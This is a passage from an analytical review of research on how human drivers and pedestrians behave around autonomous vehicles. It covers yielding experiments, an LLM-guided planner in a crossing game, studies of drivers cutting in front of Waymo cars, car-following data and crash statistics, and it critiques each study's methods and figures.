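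The always-yield car had a different fault. As it crept towards the crossing, people couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them. One participant described it as "pushy aggressive", like a driver who inches forward to hurry others along. It reminded another participant of encounters with Waymo's cars in San Francisco, in which both vehicles would stop for up to 30 seconds.

Broaddus and colleagues analysed the recordings of the same 50 drivers. Their counts for the four crossings add up to the total number of times each car went first.

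| Car | AV went first | Human went first |
|---|---|---|
| Always-yield | 48 (24%) | 151 |
| Contingent | 84 (42%) | 116 |
| Never-yield | 185 (95%) | 10 |

The "always-yield" car went first in about a quarter of its encounters because people waited until it drove through. A car that stopped well short of the line and stayed there might have received much better ratings. For a fair comparison with the contingent car, participants would also have needed to meet a car that stopped visibly when it had to yield, let the first arrival go, and gave way to the right in a tie, but none did.

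The experiment also offers some indirect evidence about lawfulness. If drivers mainly objected to having their priority taken, the never-yield car should have been less stressful when it came from the right and so had priority. The researchers found no statistically reliable evidence that right of way changed how the three cars compared on stress or relaxation, though it did change how they compared on hesitance. Legal priority apparently did little to make the never-yield car more acceptable. This gives some support to Yang and colleagues' view that manner matters more than rules, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that many participants didn't know who had priority.

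All of these ratings measure how people felt, not safety margins, and a car can put people at ease while still leaving too little room.

Broaddus and colleagues fitted formulas, which they call response maps, that use both cars' positions over the previous three seconds to predict how hard a driver accelerates or brakes, with half a second allowed for reaction. They made a separate map for each combination of crossing, type of car and which car went first that had enough data, 31 in all. In 19 of them, drivers behaved as one would expect, braking as the AV approached, waiting while it crossed and then accelerating.

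The type of car affected how people drove at some crossings. Where the cars came from opposite directions and the always-yield car ended up going first, drivers accelerated, braked, waited, and accelerated again. With the other two cars, they slowed and gave way. This stop-and-start pattern fits the confusion participants described in interviews. At another crossing, the never-yield car cleared the crossing so quickly that drivers accelerated where they would have braked for the others.

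The maps are better as descriptions than as predictions. Broaddus and colleagues point out that every map's mean squared error was below 1, out of a possible 4. But pedal use runs from −1 to 1, so always predicting zero pedal use would give an error of at most 1.

### What drivers believe about right of way

Yang and colleagues asked participants what they consider when deciding whether to yield. Of the 50 participants, 46 (92%) mentioned arrival order, 36 mentioned the other car's intended turn and 30 mentioned its speed. Only four (8%) mentioned the legal rule of yielding to the right.

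The contrast between 92% and 8% may overstate how many participants don't know the right-hand rule. The question was about what people consider, and arrival order comes first in California's handbook too, so some participants may know the right-hand rule but seldom need it. The more serious finding is that most participants thought a car going straight always has priority over one turning left. This is true when the cars meet head-on, but when they are on crossing roads, the right-hand rule applies whichever way they intend to turn.

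Suppose an AV comes from the right and is turning left, while a human driver on the other road is going straight. Both go, because the AV follows the rule that traffic from the right has priority and the human follows the rule that vehicles turning left must yield.

People's behavior was closer to the law than their interview answers were. When both cars on crossing roads made the same movement, the contingent car went first in 33 of 50 encounters if it came from the right, but in only 15 of 50 if it came from the left. Either the drivers were applying the right-hand rule without mentioning it, or the car's neural network had learned it from the recordings used to train it. When one car turned left and the other went straight, the contingent car went first in 8 of 25 encounters whichever side it came from, as though the legal rule and the belief about left turns had cancelled out. These groups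 are too small to settle the matter, but the results suggest caution about designing an AV around what drivers say in interviews.

### Norms as written instructions

Yang, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to define what makes an encounter go well and then put the result into software. They started from the 3,456 encounters they had recorded between simulated cars and pedestrians in a game much like chicken. The 96 players used one key to speed up and another to slow down.

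Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 were gone. The first to cross gained 50. A crash erased both players' points, then deducted 100 from the car's player and 150 from the pedestrian's player. The pair could therefore earn up to 150 points in a smooth encounter and received a combined penalty of 250 for a crash.

By comparing good encounters with bad ones, the team arrived at three principles. The first is that the outcome should become predictable early. They measured this with entropy:

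uncertainty = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum covers three outcomes: the car goes first, the pedestrian goes first, or they crash. If all three are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. If one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each, the uncertainty is 0.57 bits. Uncertainty dropped quickly in the best encounters and stayed high until late in those that ended in a crash.

The second principle, value alignment, uses social value orientation, an angle from egoistic (0°) to altruistic (90°) that the software estimates for each player from moment to moment. The two angles should add up to about 90°, so that one player presses on while the other holds back. Both players are pressing on if the total is lower, and both are holding back if it is higher. The third principle, advantage awareness, is that a player who starts closer or faster should go first.

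The researchers put these principles into the instructions for a large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions. Another 24 people then played against this network and three others made in the same way from different instructions. For the baseline, the researchers gave the model a neutral description of the game and its scoring, with no advice about norms. For the third network, they instructed the model to work out the other player's intentions first, and for the fourth, to fear collisions more than it valued going first.

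The paper gives the results as ratios. These ratios and the individual scores of the original 96 players imply roughly these averages for the two players combined.

| Opponent of the human player | Joint score |
|---|---|
| Software with the three principles | 119 |
| Software with instructions to fear collisions | 106 |
| Another human | 83 |
| Software with instructions to infer intentions | 79 |
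| Baseline software | About 30 |

The software with the principles scored nearly four times as much as the baseline and 43% more than pairs of humans. The first gap is so large mostly because the baseline did poorly. If crash-free games averaged 120 points, crashes in about a quarter of games would lower the average to 30. The instruction to fear collisions produced about 85% of the improvement by itself. None of the four was a conventional rule-based planner, and the game had no crosswalk or priority law, so the experiment doesn't compare adapting with following rules.

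Yang, Liu and colleagues also trained networks directly on the human recordings, but none did as well in simulated games as the one with written principles for responding to people. A network trained only on the best encounters did worse than those trained on a wider range, apparently because its data included no recoveries from a bad start. The success of written principles in this game is encouraging for anyone who wants an adaptive car whose rules a regulator can read.

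One of those instructions was to drive the car somewhat more assertively and move the pedestrian more cautiously, because the car's player lost less in a crash. That would be hard to defend on a street, where it would mean driving more assertively toward whoever has more to lose. The software did need some way to break ties. When identical copies played each other, versions without advantage awareness scored lower because nothing led the two copies to take different roles. A fleet of AVs also needs a tie-break, but its designers could choose a fairer one, such as the right of way.

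The human players averaged 68 points against the software with the principles, more than the software scored. They believed they were playing each other, so they were not knowingly exploiting a machine.

### A responsive planner that unsettled drivers

An AV can respond to people and still drive in a way they dislike. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, argue that developers rarely check for this because they judge such AVs by crashes, speed and safety margins, usually in simulation. Under their framework, developers would also assess whether the other driver feels safe and understands the AV, how much effort the encounter requires of that driver, and whether the AV completes its manoeuvre.

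One experiment tested an autonomous vehicle using the planner by Sadigh and colleagues, which predicts how a human driver will respond. Twenty people in virtual-reality headsets took part in pairs, each driving 40 highway merges. They thought their partner was always driving the other car, but in half of the merges it was the autonomous vehicle.

The AV did acceptably on the usual measures. Crashes occurred in about 3% of merges with the AV and 1% of those between people, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With only 14 crashes in total, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Participants, however, spent longer watching the AV, which the researchers take as a sign of greater effort, and felt safe less often by the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours drove differently, and several described cars in the AVs'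 colours as unpredictable or aggressive. One said that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Five of the 13 responded by taking the initiative and seven by being more careful.

Scarì and colleagues had to retune the planner for a more realistic car, and their simulator had no rear-view mirrors, so another version might do better. They also didn't test a fixed-rule car for comparison. This planner and the contingent car in New York both respond to what the other driver does, yet drivers had opposite reactions to them. The New York car decided when to go by imitating recorded drivers, while the merging planner computed the plan that scored best. If that explains the difference, an AV that responds to people also has to do so in a way they can read. This is only a plausible guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

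### Cars that only look automated

People may also change how they drive simply because they think a car is automated. To isolate this effect, Soni, Reddy and colleagues used the same Toyota Prius and professional driver on every run (*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, 2022). On some runs along a quiet Dutch road, the car looked ordinary. On others it had a fake laser scanner on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands out of sight at the bottom of the steering wheel. Eighteen men took part, driving their own cars.

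In each run, the Prius approached at 40 km/h while the participant waited beside the road. The participant lowered a hand to mark the last moment when they would still have pulled out in front of it. This measured the critical gap, the smallest gap they would accept. The participant then followed the Prius for about a kilometre and overtook it when it slowed down.

Drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of the apparent AV. Before their last three runs with it, about half read a note saying that the vehicle avoided risks and predicted other road users accurately. These drivers' average gap then fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6, a reduction of about 14 metres. They also cut back in more closely after overtaking the vehicle, 1.3 seconds ahead of it instead of 1.7. The others read that the vehicle sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, which made no significant difference. Several participants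 said they felt safe anyway, because a driver in the car could take over.

When participants were behind or beside the Prius, they kept the same distance whether or not it looked automated. Soni and colleagues suggest that drivers left less space when they were in front of the apparent AV because keeping a safe distance was then the AV's job. This pattern would be expected if drivers were exploiting AVs, and it fits the closer cut-ins other researchers have recorded in front of Waymo's cars.

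The effect of the reassuring note is less certain. Drivers read it before their final runs, so practice may explain part of the change. That group had also started with much larger gaps than the other group (8.8 seconds against 6.7). Lowering a hand carries no risk, and a car arriving 7.6 seconds later has plenty of time to slow down, so any exploitation here is mild.

Some drivers are probably much more inclined to exploit AVs than others. In a supervised web experiment with 36 people, aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of AVs, while defensive drivers treated them no differently from human drivers. In a German simulator experiment reviewed by Soni and colleagues, people under time pressure were more likely to accept a gap in front of an AV than in front of a human driver, so a commuter who is late for work may behave quite differently from a volunteer on an empty road.

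Studies disagree on whether people follow AVs more closely than human-driven cars. *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues, 2019) describes tests with three vehicles in a line. The first reproduced speeds recorded on US Highway 101, the second was either human-driven or an automated Chevy Bolt, and the third was driven by a person whose behaviour the researchers measured. Drivers were more comfortable behind the automated car and, according to Soni and colleagues' review, followed it more closely and smoothly. Soni and colleagues found no such effect with their Prius, but their satellite positioning could be wrong by 4 metres for each car, enough to hide a modest difference.

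The two teams also tested different things. A person drove the Prius the same way throughout, so only its appearance changed. Software drove the Bolt, so people may have followed it more closely because of how it moved. In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior following an autonomous vehicle* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), ten drivers followed an AV that was recognisable on some runs but not on others. According to the review's summary, those who trusted AVs followed more closely, sceptics kept further back, and those with no strong opinion drove as usual. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) separates the effects of appearance and driving style by using simulated lead vehicles that can look like an AV but drive like a person, or the reverse.

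These findings complicate the case for adaptation, because people who can see the sensors on an AV's roof may not treat it like a human driver even if it drives like one.

### Hidden drivers and pedestrians

Researchers who study pedestrians often hide a car's driver, whom they sometimes call a "ghost driver", so that the car seems to have nobody at the wheel. This lets them see how pedestrians treat a car they believe is driverless, without the risk of using one. But as Scarì and colleagues point out, a person is still driving, so these experiments can't show how people respond to an AV's own driving. Most other pedestrian experiments use vehicle movements fixed in advance, so the AVs in them don't respond to what the pedestrian does.

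Soni and colleagues found no consensus among studies on whether pedestrians and cyclists behave differently when they recognise an AV. What people have heard about AVs may matter more. In one experiment they describe, which used video animations, cyclists with right of way yielded to an AV more often after reading negative information about it. Millard-Ball's prediction that pedestrians will step out freely therefore depends on pedestrians trusting the cars to stop, and a well-publicised crash could weaken that trust.

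Much of this research takes place in virtual reality, where participants can't be hit by a vehicle. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, stress that such experiments are valid only if people behave as they would on a real street. To measure any difference in behaviour, they had 18 people try to cross in front of an AV at a real crosswalk and at a virtual copy of it.

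Pedestrians also watch each other. In *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024) put 30 people in Spain and Australia at the same virtual crosswalk, next to simulated pedestrians who were cautious or reckless. Participants tended to cross in the same gap as the group, even though reckless companions made them less confident. An AV that stops for one bold pedestrian may therefore have to wait for several more.

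### Drivers in different countries

An AV that learns to respond like the drivers in one place may not suit another. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compared drivers in New York City and Israel. As they approached an intersection, New Yorkers tended to speed up into the empty space ahead, while Israelis seemed to hesitate. When the researchers shuffled the drivers between the two groups at random, a difference as large as the observed one appeared only about 2% of the time. Israeli drivers also varied more in how sharply they corrected their steering during left turns.

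DiPirro and colleagues conclude that an AV that accelerates towards an intersection would be harder for Israeli drivers to interpret. But we can infer little about any one driver from an average difference between two places, and the difference doesn't show that people would prefer an AV with the local habit. New Yorkers, for example, recognised the never-yield car's driving and mostly disliked it.

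*Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews other national differences, such as how German and British drivers change speed to signal their intentions when joining a motorway. Some cues also vary within a country. In most of the United States and Canada, people sound the horn mainly to warn of danger, but in New York City they also use it to show impatience. A vehicle whose software treated every horn as a warning would brake when an impatient New Yorker wanted it to go faster.

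Yang and colleagues expect their contingent car to do less well in places where drivers treat right of way differently. To test this, they would need to have drivers in another country meet the same car, a version trained on local encounters, and one that followed the local law.

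## How road users behave around autonomous vehicles in real traffic

People on a public street behave more naturally around AVs than volunteers in an experiment do, because they are trying to get somewhere and usually don't know that anyone is watching them. But researchers can't control what else is happening on the street. Some researchers have studied videos of single encounters in detail, and others have measured thousands of recorded vehicle paths.

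### Eleven seconds at the kerb

In "The Halting Problem" (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while trying out self-driving cars. The videos showed Waymo cars and Teslas, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, so only some of the footage shows AVs.

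University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a video in which a family of four stands at the curb of a residential street in the United States, with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car approaches and slows. The two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts too, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. A passenger in the back lowers the window and shouts an apology, explaining that the car is driving itself.

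Road users communicate a great deal through movement. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) lists five elements of this communication: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. People combine these to make and accept offers, make requests or show that they are in a hurry. In one encounter, a driverless car slowed and seemed to be offering to let a family cross, but the adults waved to decline. A human driver would then most likely have driven on, or stopped and waited until the family had crossed. The driverless car came to a full stop, which looked like a second, firmer offer, then moved off just as the family accepted it.

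According to Brown, the car stopped to avoid hitting pedestrians and didn't understand their signals. People at the kerb can't tell a precautionary stop from a stop to give way. The car slowed and stopped for the family, but it responded only to where they were. Software that recognised the wave could have saved the 11 seconds. A much simpler change would have prevented the fright, such as a fixed rule that a car which has stopped for people must not pull away while any of them is stepping into the road.

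Brown writes that the cars in the recordings most often responded to unusual situations by halting. Some of these situations were minor. One car halted at a four-way stop because another driver was slow to enter the junction, and another halted because a traffic cone was slightly out of place. Human drivers usually clear up such misunderstandings with a gesture, the horn or a glance.

The footage shows how these misunderstandings arise, but not how often. People are more likely to upload an eventful ride than a dull one, and the researchers looked for moments where something had gone wrong. Human drivers misread each other too, and the videos can't show whether the cars did so more often. The study is also dated, because companies have changed their software many times since 2023.

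Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States himself. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he describes how they stop at a four-way intersection and wait a very long time before going. Sometimes a car sets off at the same moment as another driver, then stops again. Coordination theory predicts such false starts when both sides correct themselves at once.

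Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University rode self-driving shuttle buses over a long period and filmed how people reacted to them. A bus that suddenly stops in front of people in a hurry frustrates them, even if stopping is technically the safest thing to do. She says human interaction has no "time-out mode", so a vehicle should notice when somebody is making room for it and accelerate promptly. Both researchers' recordings suggest that hesitation is still a problem, but neither gives counts, so it is unclear whether it has become less common.

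People can also misread the gap a self-driving car leaves. Vice's *Driving is social, autonomous cars aren't, argues computer scientist* reports on Brown's earlier videos of Tesla's Autopilot, another driver-assistance system. In one, a driver takes the space between two self-driving cars as a polite invitation to merge, when the system was only keeping a safe distance.

### Cutting in front of Waymo's cars

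Waymo has published the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of short recordings of the traffic around its cars in several American cities. Each recording gives the position and speed of the AV and nearby vehicles ten times a second, so researchers can compare how drivers on the same roads treat the AV with how they treat each other.

Alhuraish and colleagues searched 25,906 of these recordings, each about nine seconds long, for cars that changed lanes directly in front of another vehicle. At the moment a car entered the lane, they measured the gap between its rear bumper and the front bumper of the vehicle behind.

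| | In front of the AV | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 m to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the cutting-in car | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The two-metre difference in the median is very unlikely to be chance, and it persisted when the researchers compared only cut-ins where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. But the difference is modest. If someone picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the gap in front of the AV would be smaller only about 57% of the time.

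The smallest gaps were rarer in front of the AV, the opposite of what one would expect if drivers were bullying it. Gaps in front of the AV cluster between 5 and 10 metres, while those in front of human drivers spread out in both directions. Measurement error may explain part of the spread. The system has the AV's exact length, but it must estimate where another car begins and ends, sometimes from 75 metres away. *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the measured size of a vehicle in similar recordings can change from moment to moment. Such errors would scatter the measured gaps between human drivers, but they wouldn't by themselves move the median by two metres.

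Alhuraish and colleagues treat the difference in speeds as a sign of exploitation. They argue that drivers approach the AV at a higher "closing speed", so they must expect it to make room. But that figure is the speed of the cutting-in car minus the speed of the AV, and because the cutting-in car is in front, it is pulling away when it is faster. The researchers counted only 61 of the 706 cut-ins in which the AV was gaining on the car ahead. If everyone held the median speeds in the table, the gap in front of the AV would grow to match the other gap in a little over two seconds.

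A driver who is pulling away can safely accept less room, which may explain some of the two metres. The comparison at similar speeds doesn't rule this out, because it matched the speed of the vehicle behind, not the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The AV's response also suggests that most of these cut-ins were mild. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the AV slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers, both far from an emergency stop. The alarming cut-in that the paper presents as representative was unusual, because the AV was already gaining on the car when the car entered the lane, which happened in fewer than one cut-in in ten. The driver braked after moving over, and the AV came within 1.1 seconds of hitting the car.

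The method for detecting cut-ins also seems to need checking. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the researchers' 0.5-second minimum. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) found averages of 3.6 seconds for brisk lane changes and 4.6 for gentle ones in the same dataset. The two teams timed different parts of the manoeuvre, but a car can hardly settle into a new lane in 0.6 seconds. Some of the "cut-ins" may be tracking errors or cars going round a bend.

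The median smallest distance during the lane change in front of the AV is also impossible as defined, because at 12.1 metres it is 4.5 metres larger than the median gap on entering the lane. The discrepancy is about a car length, so one of the two measurements may run from centre to centre. The two-metre difference should count as provisional until somebody checks a sample of the events by eye.

### Old software and smoothed recordings

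The 2026 paper on cut-ins is based on much older driving data. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that the dataset has contained the same 103,354 recordings since its release in 2021. Later versions added details such as better maps but no new driving, so nearly all the AVs in it were running pre-2021 software.

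Alhuraish and colleagues don't say whether safety drivers were aboard. At that time Waymo offered public rides without a safety driver only around Phoenix, so most of the cars in the other cities probably had one. Few drivers in those cities could have encountered Waymos often enough to learn to take advantage of them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people treat the driverless robotaxis of 2026.

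To test the Waymo dataset, Zhang and colleagues filmed driverless robotaxis from a helicopter in Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, in January 2023 and compared the footage with the dataset. Short headways and sharp braking were more common in the helicopter footage. In the seven cases where a robotaxi waited behind a human driver at a red light, it crossed the starting line about two seconds after that driver, a shorter gap than for any AV in the Waymo dataset.

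The newer software may have been less hesitant, but Zhang and colleagues can't be sure, because the locations and recording methods also differed. Waymo also smooths its recordings, using later data to correct earlier estimates of a vehicle's position. This removes errors but also makes abrupt braking look gentler, and researchers would look for abrupt braking to tell whether a cut-in had put anyone in danger.

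### Driving behind an AV

Results conflict on how closely people follow AVs, both in real traffic and on test tracks. Li and colleagues summarise two analyses of Waymo's recordings. In one, Wen and colleagues found that drivers behind an AV kept shorter headways, varied their speed less and had a longer time to collision (the time until they would hit the car ahead if neither changed speed) than drivers behind a human-driven car. In the other, Hu and colleagues found no significant difference, except that drivers left less space behind AVs in congestion.

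Wen's results are compatible, because a driver can follow closely and still have a long time to collision by matching the speed of the car ahead. A driver 15 metres behind and gaining at 1 m/s has 15 seconds, while one 20 metres behind and gaining at 2 m/s has only ten. Matching speed may be easier behind an AV because it changes speed smoothly. If so, drivers are benefiting from how the AV drives without making anyone worse off.

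Li and colleagues attribute the conflicting findings to small samples. An earlier team could extract only 274 cases of a person following an AV from the Waymo data. Li and colleagues collected 29,449 such cases, and 42,892 of a person following another human driver, from recordings by 20 self-driving cars that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran on a fixed route in Palo Alto, California. They first had to correct false speeds of zero at the beginning and end of each recorded scene. They provide the data but leave comparing the two groups to others.

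*Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* also uses Lyft's recordings, along with an older dataset of ordinary traffic. Headways behind AVs were shorter on average and varied less, which agrees with Wen and colleagues. The researchers controlled for road type, lane and time of day, but the recordings came from different places and years, which makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to the AVs.

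A change in traffic can look like a change in how people drive. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which a growing share of the trucks were automated. As that share grew, the proportion of following time that drivers spent less than a second behind the vehicle ahead fell from 13.9% to 7.7%. This happened because drivers spent more of their time behind trucks, where they leave more room anyway, and not because automated trucks made them more careful. Drivers kept gaps under 1.5 seconds for 28.3% of their time behind cars and 13.2% of their time behind trucks, and neither figure changed significantly as more trucks became automated.

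Comparisons on real roads have the same problem. The AVs in a company's recordings are a few models of car that tend to use certain lanes and speeds, while the human-driven vehicles range from hatchbacks to vans. A fair comparison needs human-driven cars of similar size in similar traffic.

### Gentle lane changes

Chung and colleagues studied 7,636 lane changes in the Waymo dataset and found a more encouraging result. They used a statistical method to sort vehicles into two groups by how they moved, and labelled the groups "cooperative" and "defective". Cooperative drivers changed lanes slowly and at a shallow angle, while defective drivers changed lanes faster and gained speed by doing so. When another vehicle moved in front of them, cooperative drivers slowed down to make room.

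Waymo's cars were in the cooperative group more often than human drivers, at 69.0% against 57.9% when changing lanes, and 33.1% against 26.1% when another vehicle moved in front of them. Counts in the paper also show how people treated AVs, which bears more directly on exploitation:

| Share of human drivers in the cooperative group | Dealing with an AV | Dealing with a human driver |
|---|---|---|
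| When changing lanes in front of it | 61.4% | 56.9% |
| When it changed lanes in front of them | 32.5% | 25.5% |

People were, if anything, a little more considerate towards the AV. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding on cut-ins, because Chung and colleagues didn't sort drivers by the size of the gap. A driver who moves smoothly into the lane seven metres in front of an AV counts as cooperative. Some drivers also get too favourable a label, because a follower who slows sharply may be making room or may just be approaching a red light. Chung and colleagues caution that the dataset has inaccuracies and present the work mainly as a method.

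They also estimated how much each driver would gain from either style. For either driver, these gains resembled a game of chicken in fewer than 1% of lane changes. Merging may therefore be less of a contest than reaching a crossing at the same time, although the data include only successful lane changes, not failed attempts to push in.

In simulations based on these estimates, cooperation spread over time whether AVs made up 20%, 50% or 80% of traffic, contrary to the prediction that drivers will learn to exploit AVs. But the simulated drivers could only choose between always cooperating and always defecting, so they couldn't adopt the strategy that worries people most, which is to cooperate with other humans but push in front of AVs.

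### Exploitation or justified trust

Drivers who cut in closer to an AV may be exploiting it, because they know it will give way where a human driver might speed up or honk. Or they may trust it to brake. If the AV reliably detects a car moving over and slows in time, a shorter gap isn't necessarily more dangerous. Alhuraish and colleagues call this second possibility "implicit recalibration" and acknowledge that their data can't distinguish it from exploitation.

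The size of the effect is compatible with drivers trusting the AVs. At 45 km/h, roughly the speed of the AVs in these cut-ins, a car covers two metres in 0.16 seconds, so an AV that reacts that much sooner than a human driver would make up for the lost space. This calculation does not show whether the Waymo cars of that period did react sooner, and drivers had no way of measuring it. Their trust is justified only if it matches what the AV can do, including on a wet road or when a truck hides the car cutting in.

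A software update could help show whether drivers cut in front of autonomous vehicles because they rely on the cars' emergency braking or because the cars make room for them. A company could leave the emergency braking unchanged but stop its cars from dropping back to restore a long gap after every cut-in. Drivers who had been exploiting the extra room would gain less from cutting in and should do it less often, while those who relied on the brakes would have no reason to change. The company could run both versions in the same city at the same time and compare them.

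Researchers would also need to compare how the same drivers cut in front of AVs and human-driven cars, because the people who cut in front of AVs may be bolder than other drivers. Varying whether an AV is recognisable, as researchers have done on test tracks, would show whether drivers are responding to its reputation or to the way it moves. Recordings should last for minutes, since a nine-second clip can't show whether a driver had been watching the AV before moving over. They should also include failed attempts to cut in. If drivers are exploiting AVs, they should cut in closest where it saves them the most time, such as at a queue for an exit. If they trust the AV's brakes, they should also cut in close on a half-empty road.

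Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that AVs allow at least two metres more room for cars in the next lane. The larger gap would protect passengers from a sudden cut-in, but it could also encourage more drivers to cut in. The researchers also ask whether AVs should vary their behaviour slightly to make them harder to exploit. If drivers are leaving less room because the AV is reliable, making it less predictable would remove their reason for trusting it, but some might not notice the change until after they had pulled in front.

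## What crash records and speed studies show

Drivers expect the car in front to do roughly what they would do. If an AV stops completely where most people roll through, or brakes for a pedestrian who only meant to wave it on, the driver behind may run into it. People who want AVs to drive more like humans often use this risk to argue that cautious, lawful driving can itself cause crashes. They also argue that a car that keeps to the speed limit is a hazard when everyone around it is speeding.

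### Hit from behind

Since 2014, California has required companies that test AVs to report every crash, however slight the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites an analysis of the reports up to March 2017. In most of the reported crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the AV, usually at or near zero speed.

Such reports exaggerate the pattern because human drivers seldom report minor collisions. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed 736 federal reports of AV crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 159 of these crashes (22%) to the police. The AV was stationary in 58% of all the crashes, but in only 38% of those 159.

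Rear-end crashes can also make up a large share of AV crashes even if AVs have no more of them per mile than human drivers do. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with a benchmark built from police records for the same counties. It weights the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most, leaves out freeways, and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. The totals in the last row are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

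| Injury crashes to June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| **All types, including those not listed** | **about 1,024** | **about 183** | **−82%** |

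Waymo had half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as the human benchmark, but they make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with about 17% of the benchmark's. Their share is large because most other kinds of crash almost disappeared. According to Jang, Waymo's peer-reviewed analysis of its first 56.7 million miles, published in 2025, also found the largest reduction at intersections.

### Who hit whom

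Waymo's front-to-rear figures combine crashes in which its car hit another vehicle with crashes in which another vehicle hit its car. Teoh and colleagues separated the two for Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles and compared them with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same urban areas.

| Rear-end crashes between two vehicles | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
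|---|---|---|---|
| The driver or AV hit the car ahead | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Another car hit it from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

Someone else ran into the AV in 13 of these 15 crashes, or 87%. That share is high because the AVs so rarely run into anyone, so it doesn't show that they get hit for driving strangely. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they hit each other. The interval around that estimate just includes no difference, but leaves very little room for a higher rate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) had hinted at this before *Rise of the machines*. It covered 6.1 million miles with safety drivers aboard, and Waymo's software ran into the back of another vehicle once, in a simulation, after a driver cut in and braked immediately.

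Most other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Jang gets round this by comparing the two roles within rear-end crashes, a method called quasi-induced exposure. If drivers get hit from behind roughly in proportion to how much they drive, then the number of times they are hit can stand in for mileage:

striking ratio = crashes in which the AV hit the vehicle ahead ÷ crashes in which another vehicle hit the AV

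In crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, other vehicles hit driverless AVs about eight times for each time an AV hit another vehicle. The ratio of hitting to being hit was 0.121 for AVs, compared with 1 for human drivers. Without the largest operator, the AV ratio was similar, at 0.143, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

These ratios can be applied to Waymo's more recent figures. Suppose that human drivers would have been hit in half of their 169 expected rear-end injury crashes, or about 85. If Waymo's 88 crashes split 13 to 2, as the earlier ones did, other drivers hit its cars about 76 times, only 10% below the human rate. The 10% is rough because the split comes from an earlier period and includes crashes without injuries. Still, most of Waymo's advantage in rear-end injury crashes probably comes from hitting other vehicles less often, and much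 less of it from being hit less often.

The crash records contradict the claim that AVs get hit far more often than human drivers, but they don't rule out that odd driving gets AVs hit more often than they otherwise would be. A driver who never looks at a phone should brake late and hard less often than the average driver, and so should get hit less. If Waymo's cars get hit nearly as often as average, odd driving may be offsetting part of the benefit of never being distracted.

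### Why totals can't isolate driving style

Testing the weaker claim would require knowing how the AV was moving just before each crash. Jang looked instead at how often it was stationary at impact. In rear-end crashes, 52% of AVs were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven vehicles, and Jang finds no sign in this that abrupt braking gets AVs hit. But a car that brakes abruptly may well be hit while it is still slowing down, so the lower figure for AVs doesn't rule out abrupt braking.

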